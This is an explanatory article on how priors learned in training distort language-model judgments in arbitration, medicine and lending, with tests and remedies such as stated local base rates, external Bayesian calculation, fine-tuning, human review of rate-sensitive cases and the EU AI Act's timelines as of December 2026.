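Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* uses a language model to do part of the arbitrator's work. The association launched it in November 2025 for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses, and has since opened it to commercial disputes that meet the same conditions. Both parties have to agree to use it.

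The American Arbitration Association stresses on its website that the system "does not make case decisions on its own". Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), parties who choose the process consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which a human arbitrator then reviews and finalizes.

| What the AI produces | Who can correct it | Do the parties see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of each side's claims, evidence and legal authority | The parties | Yes |
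| Summaries of the whole case, with key issues and a timeline | The parties comment, and the arbitrator reviews | Yes |
| Analysis of the key issues | The arbitrator | No |
| Draft award with brief reasons, and damages where relevant | The arbitrator, who may approve, edit or rewrite it | No |

The parties can check what went into the decision but not the step where a prior would matter most. They see only the final award. They then have ten business days to request corrections of clerical or arithmetical mistakes, and the arbitrator can't reopen the decision on the claims.

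Under the rules, both the AI and the human arbitrator may consider only the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. But the association trained the AI on its own past construction awards (more than 1,500, according to the legal publisher Best Lawyers), and that training can give the AI a prior.

Suppose contractors won 70% of the claims for delay in those awards, and the system adopted that figure as its prior. In a new case, the documents are twice as probable if the owner is right as if the contractor is. With an even prior, the owner would have a 67% probability of being right. With the learned prior, the odds in the contractor's favour fall only from 7 to 3 to 7 to 6, a probability of 54%, so the system drafts an award for the contractor. If the documents favoured neither side, the contractor would win on the prior alone, much as the pedestrian would win against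 the Blue Bus company. These numbers are invented, but the worry is plausible. Best Lawyers has asked which cases were in the training data and who won them.

Human arbitrators also learn from past cases, and parties often want that experience. But the rules require a human arbitrator to disclose anything that might raise reasonable doubts about impartiality. If a party objects on such grounds, the association removes the arbitrator and the AI appoints another. The rules contain no such procedure for the AI itself, so a party who distrusts it has to refuse the process at the start.

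The American Arbitration Association says in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) that starting with one narrow type of case let it test and validate the system's accuracy, oversight and transparency. It also describes evaluations for reliability and potential bias. The results on its main product page concern speed and cost, with disputes resolved 20–25% faster and savings of 35–45%.

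Even those results need careful interpretation. The figure for speed already appeared in the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which attributed it to early testing three weeks before the launch. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, so the figure can't originally have come from completed live cases. Speed and low cost also don't show whether an award favours the right side.

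The product page links to a technical overview, which a party should read before agreeing to the process. The most useful results would be how often each type of party wins and how often the human arbitrator changes the outcome in the AI's draft. The law firm Travers Smith has pointed out that the parties in an individual case can't see whether the arbitrator confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. If arbitrators almost never change an outcome, either the drafts are very good or the review is weak, and the only way to tell which is to have someone decide the same cases independently from the same files.

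Researchers also need to report the model version with their results. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* points out that different models, and different versions of the same model, produce systematically different outcomes in disputes. An update could therefore change the prior after two companies sign a contract but before they have a dispute.

The association could test for a learned prior with invented disputes in which the documents are evenly balanced. Contractors would bring half of the claims and owners the other half. Since a claimant who hasn't proved the claim should lose, the AI should reject contractors' and owners' claims equally often. If contractors win many more of these cases than owners do, the AI is deciding them based on what it learned from past awards.

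## Where priors come from and how to correct them

A wrong prior can come from the text a model learned from, from ideas about what is desirable, or from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The source matters because most remedies work on priors from only some of these sources. Putting a clinic's disease rate in the prompt may override a rate the model learned from the internet, but it won't widen a range of answers that later training has narrowed.

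### Frequency in training text

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, so it learns how often people write things. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that this affects its answers even when a question has one correct answer and probability should play no part. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

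The last term is how common the output is as text, regardless of the question. Suppose a list contains 29 words and the evidence favours 29 over 30 by 3 to 1, but 30 appears in text five times as often as 29. The odds are then 5 to 3 in favour of 30, the wrong answer.

McCoy and colleagues asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 to reverse sequences of words. It got 97% right when the correct answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it was an improbable one. It was also good at decoding a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places but bad at one that shifts them by 12. The 13-place shift appears over 100 times as often in internet text. The researchers used simple prompts, and better prompting can raise a model's accuracy considerably, so they claimed only that improbable answers are harder for a model.

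Priors matter even in a system that only extracts facts from documents and leaves ordinary software to calculate the probabilities. If a patient's record contains an unusual dose, the model might write down the usual one. A tester should therefore check the extraction on records with rare values, because a random sample will contain few of them.

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, tested how far text frequencies alone can get on medical questions. They took 719 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each asking for the most likely of five diagnoses. GPT-4o picked out five clinical concepts from each question, such as "double vision". A program then counted how often each diagnosis $d$ appeared in a model's training text, $C(d)$, and how often it appeared near each concept $x_i$, $C(d, x_i)$. It chose the diagnosis with the highest value of

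$$\frac{C(d)}{N} \times \prod_i \frac{C(d, x_i)}{C(d)}$$

where $N$ is the length of the text. The first factor is the prior, and the rest are the likelihoods of the symptoms, which the formula treats as independent.

In one question, the options included amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which appeared 337,568 times in the text, and polymyositis, a muscle disease that appeared 58,044 times. The prior therefore favoured ALS by almost 6 to 1. The symptom counts favoured polymyositis by about 700 to 1, so the combined odds were about 120 to 1 for polymyositis. The program ranked the correct answer, myasthenia gravis, above both. How often people write about a disease depends on its fame and research funding as well as how common it is, so a prior based on these counts can be badly wrong for a clinic.

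Using the training text of the language model OLMo 7B, the program got 46.7% of the questions right, compared with 44.1% for OLMo itself. Using an open reconstruction of LLaMA 65B's training text, it got 44.5% right, compared with 47.0% for LLaMA. Guessing would get 20%. A model can therefore reach these exam scores without weighing evidence in any sophisticated way, so a hospital shouldn't take such a score as proof that it does.

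The result doesn't show that language models work by counting. The program and OLMo were both right on 24.8% of the questions, barely more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. If OLMo had been using the same counts, the overlap would have been much closer to the maximum possible, 44.1%. The experiment also can't show how much the prior contributed, because most of the formula consists of likelihoods. Both models are far weaker than current ones.

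### Ideals mixed with averages

Some errors come from confusing what is common with what is good. According to *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024), models' sampled answers shift from what is statistically likely towards an ideal. Bear and Knobe had described people's idea of what is normal as a similar mix of the common and the ideal. However, the ideals of models and people did not always match.

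Suppose patients take 60% of their prescribed doses on average, though ideally they would take all of them. A model that leans towards the ideal might estimate 75%, and a doctor who relied on that estimate would expect too much from the treatment. Stating the true average in the prompt may not correct the estimate, because models also shifted towards the ideal with new concepts that they learned only from the prompt.

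A tester can look for this by inventing a measurement and giving the model the same figures twice, once with a note that high values are healthy and once with a note that they are harmful. The note doesn't affect which values are common, so the model's estimate of a typical value should be the same both times.

### The training that follows

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) identifies this stage as the source of the poor spread in a model's repeated answers. The problem already appears in the model's next-word probabilities, so the software that picks the word isn't the cause. It also affects anything researchers calculate from many such answers, such as survey results when a model stands in for a thousand respondents.

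A narrow histogram may therefore reflect this training rather than a confident prior. A tester can compare it with a distribution that the model states. If the stated distribution is much wider, the tester shouldn't use the histogram to measure uncertainty, but should also check the stated distribution against the model's decisions.

Later training doesn't explain every fault. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) found that models were poor at learning a user's preferences from their choices. Models that had only learned to predict text were no better, so going back to a model without later training wouldn't help.

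### Why a model can't ignore what it knows

Telling the model to ignore its background knowledge costs nothing, but it can't leave the model without a prior. One way to see this is to treat the model as inferring what kind of text it is reading. *Everything Is Prediction* describes this account, in which the prompt is evidence about a hidden concept $z$:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_z p(\text{answer} \mid z)\,p(z \mid \text{prompt})$$

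By Bayes' rule, $p(z \mid \text{prompt})$ is proportional to $p(\text{prompt} \mid z)\,p(z)$, and $p(z)$ comes from training. An instruction to ignore background knowledge is just more text in the prompt. It can change which concepts seem likely, but the model still uses what it learned in training to interpret the instruction and everything else. (Real models pass only some of the tests of this account. For example, the order of the examples in a prompt affects their predictions.)

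The instruction to ignore the base rate would fail even if a model could obey it perfectly, because there is no neutral prior to use instead. The breast cancer test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 10% of women without it. If the model treats "cancer" and "no cancer" as equally likely, a positive result means an 89% chance of cancer. If it treats cancer, a harmless cyst and healthy tissue as equally likely, and the test is positive for 10% of women in each of the last two groups, the chance is 80%. In a screening programme, the right answer is about 7.5%. Ignoring the base rate replaces a sensible prior with a much worse one that depends on how the model divides up the possibilities.

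In an experiment with economic data, Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o kept using remembered outcomes after they told it to ignore them. A developer should tell the model which prior to use instead of telling it what to ignore.

### State the local base rate

A useful base rate comes with its source, its period and the population it describes. For example, the prompt could state that 20 of the last 200 patients referred to this clinic had the disease, according to confirmed diagnoses from January to June 2026. A reviewer can then check the figure and notice when it is out of date.

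The base rate must come from a population that was not already selected for the evidence the model will use to update that rate. Suppose 10% of patients who come to a clinic with chest pain have a certain disease, and chest pain is three times as common among people with the disease as among people without it. If the prompt states the 10% rate and the model then treats the patient's chest pain as new evidence, it will calculate a risk of 25%. The correct figure is 10%, because the rate already takes the chest pain into account.

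The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. A model may ignore the stated rate, or it may repeat that rate for every patient regardless of their record. In Li and colleagues' coin experiments, models told to assume a certain probability never revised it over the next 100 flips. A tester can detect both problems with the odds form of Bayes' rule.

1. Keep the patient's record the same and change the stated rate from 1% to 10%. The prior odds rise by a factor of 11, so the odds in the model's answers should too. If the answers are 20% and 30%, the odds have risen only by a factor of 1.7, and the model is mostly using its own prior.
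2. Keep the rate the same and change the test result from positive to negative. For the breast cancer test, the odds should fall by a factor of 36. If they barely move, the model is repeating the rate.

The tester should also compare how often the model defers before and after the change, since Yamin and colleagues found that adding probabilities to a prompt affected deferral too.

### Supply the cases and count them

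If nobody has calculated a local rate, the developer can give the model the individual cases. Models weighed evidence from coin flips much better when they wrote out the counts before estimating, but ordinary software can count more reliably than a model can.

The choice of cases matters more than their format. A doctor who supplies twenty memorable patients will probably include too many rare diseases, and the model cannot detect this. Using consecutive patients avoids the problem. The number of cases also limits how precisely the rate can be estimated. If 20 of 200 patients had the disease, the best estimate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 15%.

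More cases help only if the model can find the answer by counting. When Qiu and colleagues showed models 30 rounds of a user's flight choices instead of 5, the models' recommendations did not improve meaningfully. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help much either. A model can estimate a coin's bias from the proportion of heads, but to infer a traveller's preferences for price, duration and departure time, it has to find a combination that explains all the choices together.

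### Calculate the probability outside the model

A conventional program can combine the base rate with the evidence, as MoBayes does for diagnoses. Qiu and colleagues gave a program only part of the work. They asked models to rate a user's preferences, such as how much the user cared about price on a scale from 1 to 5, and had a program choose the flight from those ratings. This generally worked better than asking the models to recommend a flight directly. A developer could try it with an existing system, since it requires no training.

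A formal model only works if someone can write down how the preferences or symptoms lead to the answer. That is easy for flights with four features, but hard for an online shop with thousands of products and free-text descriptions. A formal model can also be too rigid. In a study by Qiu and colleagues, a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly performed best with simulated travellers. Real people sometimes chose flights that contradicted their own stated preferences, and with them the language models trained to imitate the program did better.

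### Fine-tune on an ideal updater's answers

Qiu and colleagues provide good evidence that fine-tuning can improve how a model revises its beliefs. In each of the five rounds of their main task, the model recommended one of three flights to a simulated traveller and then learned which one the traveller had chosen. The traveller had one of 624 possible sets of preferences, which the model could not see. After every round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

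The ideal updater was a program that began by treating all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely and revised their probabilities after each choice. Its accuracy rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five, while human participants' accuracy rose from 39% to 47%. Among the untrained language models, Llama 3 70B did best, with 58% after five rounds. Most of the others barely improved after the first round.

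The researchers then trained three smaller models on conversations in which the program made the recommendations. For comparison, they trained other copies on conversations in which an all-knowing assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. The table shows accuracy in percent. Random guessing on flights would score 33.

| Model | Training | Flights, after 1 round | Flights, after 5 rounds | Hotels, final round | Web shopping, final round |
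|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Correct answers | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bayesian guesses | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 36 | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B | Correct answers | 48 | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B | Bayesian guesses | 57 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct answers | 43 | 53 | 48 | 66 |
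| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayesian guesses | 55 | 68 | 59 | 69 |

Training a model on a program's guesses, which are often wrong, works better than training it on the correct answers, probably because the correct answers depend on preferences the model can't see. Early in a conversation, nothing in the text explains why the traveller wants the second flight, so a model trained on this answer learns to pick a flight without a reason. The program bases its guesses only on the choices so far, which the model can also see. Qiu and colleagues expected imitating these guesses to teach a model to stay uncertain for longer.

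The models had trained only on flights, so their gains on hotels and shopping suggest that they learned something general about revising beliefs. The shopping result is more impressive because that task used descriptions of real products. Still, all three tasks involve inferring a customer's taste from choices. The study didn't test whether the gains extend to diagnosing patients or assessing borrowers, which differ more from the training task.

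An experiment with 500 real people showed a drawback of training the models. The untrained models did well from the start because their priors already included most people's preference for cheaper flights, although only the trained models improved over the rounds. But the program used to train them had initially assumed that travellers were as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones. A bank that copied this method and treated default and repayment as equally likely would risk teaching its model a base rate of 50%, so the program should start from the bank's real default rate.

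The researchers trained only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and left open whether the training would help larger models or those that reason before answering. Work on similar training continued in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026). Fine-tuning also requires access to the model and staff who can repeat all the tests afterwards, so most hospitals and lenders should try the cheaper remedies first.

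### Find the cases that depend on the base rate

Human review is the most expensive remedy because the cost recurs with every case. It makes sense to reserve it for cases where a sensitivity procedure shows that a reasonable disagreement about the base rate would change the decision.

1. Choose a low, a central and a high base rate from local records, and write down the reasons for each.
2. Run the whole decision under each rate, changing nothing else. Repeat each run several times, because a model's answers vary by chance.
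3. If the decision is the same under all three rates, let it stand. If it changes, send the case to a person, together with the three results.

Suppose the clinic with 20 ill patients among its last 200 uses 10% as its central rate. The records alone give a range of 6–15%, but referrals vary over the year, so the clinic widens the range to 5–20%. It treats patients whose risk exceeds 20%.

| Patient | Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Risk at 5% | Risk at 10% | Risk at 20% | Result |
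|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 1% | 2% | 5% | Don't treat |
| B | 2 | 10% | 18% | 33% | Review |
| C | 4 | 17% | 31% | 50% | Review |
| D | 8 | 30% | 47% | 67% | Treat |

If a program calculates the probabilities, the clinic can work out in advance which patients will need review. Let $o_{\text{low}}$ and $o_{\text{high}}$ be the odds for the lowest and highest base rates, and $o_t$ the odds at the treatment threshold, here 20 to 80, or 0.25. The decision changes when

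$$\frac{o_t}{o_{\text{high}}} < \text{likelihood ratio} < \frac{o_t}{o_{\text{low}}}$$

For this clinic, that means a ratio between 1 and 4.75. With better records, the clinic might narrow the range of base rates to between 8% and 12%. Only patients with a ratio between 1.8 and 2.9 would then need review, so patient C no longer would. The doctors' time saved can therefore make up for the effort of collecting more data.

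If the model doesn't use the rate in its prompt, every decision will look stable and the procedure will give false reassurance. The tester first has to confirm that the model's answers respond to the rate as they should.

A stable decision can also be wrong because the model misjudged the evidence. GPT-4's answers about cardiac ischemia implied a likelihood ratio of about 72, when the correct figure was 2 or 3. At base rates of 1% and 4%, a ratio of 72 gives risks of 42% and 75%, so a clinic with a 20% threshold would treat the patient in both cases. With a ratio of 2.5, the risks are about 2% and 9%, and the clinic would not treat the patient in either case. Trying three versions of a prior also makes no sense where the law excludes that prior altogether, as with race in lending or an arrest in a criminal trial.

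Comparing a model's answers with those of a simple program can catch some errors that the procedure misses. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, OLMo and the counting program gave the same diagnosis for 38.3% of the questions, and 64.7% of those answers were correct. When they disagreed, OLMo was right only about 31% of the time. Both were too weak for clinical use, but a hospital could run the same comparison with its own system and a table of local disease rates.

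Reviewers need to see both the model's conclusion and the assumptions it depends on. A reviewer who knows that patient B's treatment depends on whether 10% or 20% of referrals are ill can investigate that rate or order another test.

### Repeat the tests after every update

A model update can change any source of a prior. New training text contains different frequencies, and new instruction training can change the ideals and the spread of answers. The provider may also change the default amount of reasoning, which had large effects on some of GPT-5's decisions.

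Retesting only the tasks that the provider claims to have changed is also unsafe. Training Qiu and colleagues' models on flight recommendations also changed how they recommended hotels and clothes. That change was welcome, but an update meant to improve customer service could similarly change loan decisions.

Before switching to a new version of a model, the tester should run it on a fixed set of past cases and compare the results with the old version's. The tester also needs to run the old version twice to measure how often its answers vary by chance. Suppose a lender has 500 stored applications. The old version's two runs differ on 15 of them, and the new version's decisions differ from the old version's on 60. If 50 of those 60 decisions changed from approval to refusal, the new version probably uses a higher default rate or gives more weight to losses. Having both versions estimate each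 applicant's default risk helps to show which. The set should include borderline cases, since a small change in the prior won't affect decisions in clear ones.

The base rates in the prompt can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. A lender should update its loan default rate on a schedule and rerun the stored cases after each update.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets testing and documentation duties for high-risk systems. The main duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. None of these duties will apply yet in December 2026.

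| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | Apply since February 2025, with new bans on intimate imagery made without consent and on child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | Apply |
| Transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content | Apply since 2 August 2026, though generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule |
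| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as credit assessment | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The postponed duties include risk management, testing, data governance, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and standards for accuracy and robustness. The National Law Review lists credit assessment, employment and law enforcement among the stand-alone uses. The Act's list also covers systems that help courts apply the law to the facts of a case. The law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the amendments did not suspend duties that already applied.

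To check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a tester may need data on people's ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally restricts. The amended Act now lets companies process such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not work. They must limit access to the data, not pass it on to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. For systems outside the high-risk category, the Act permits this kind of testing but does not require it.

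Updating a system can also change its legal duties. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. After a significant change, the provider must meet all the high-risk requirements, including a formal assessment of whether the system complies. Replacing the language model inside a credit system could count as such a change, so a lender that plans to rely on the exemption should get legal advice before accepting a new version.
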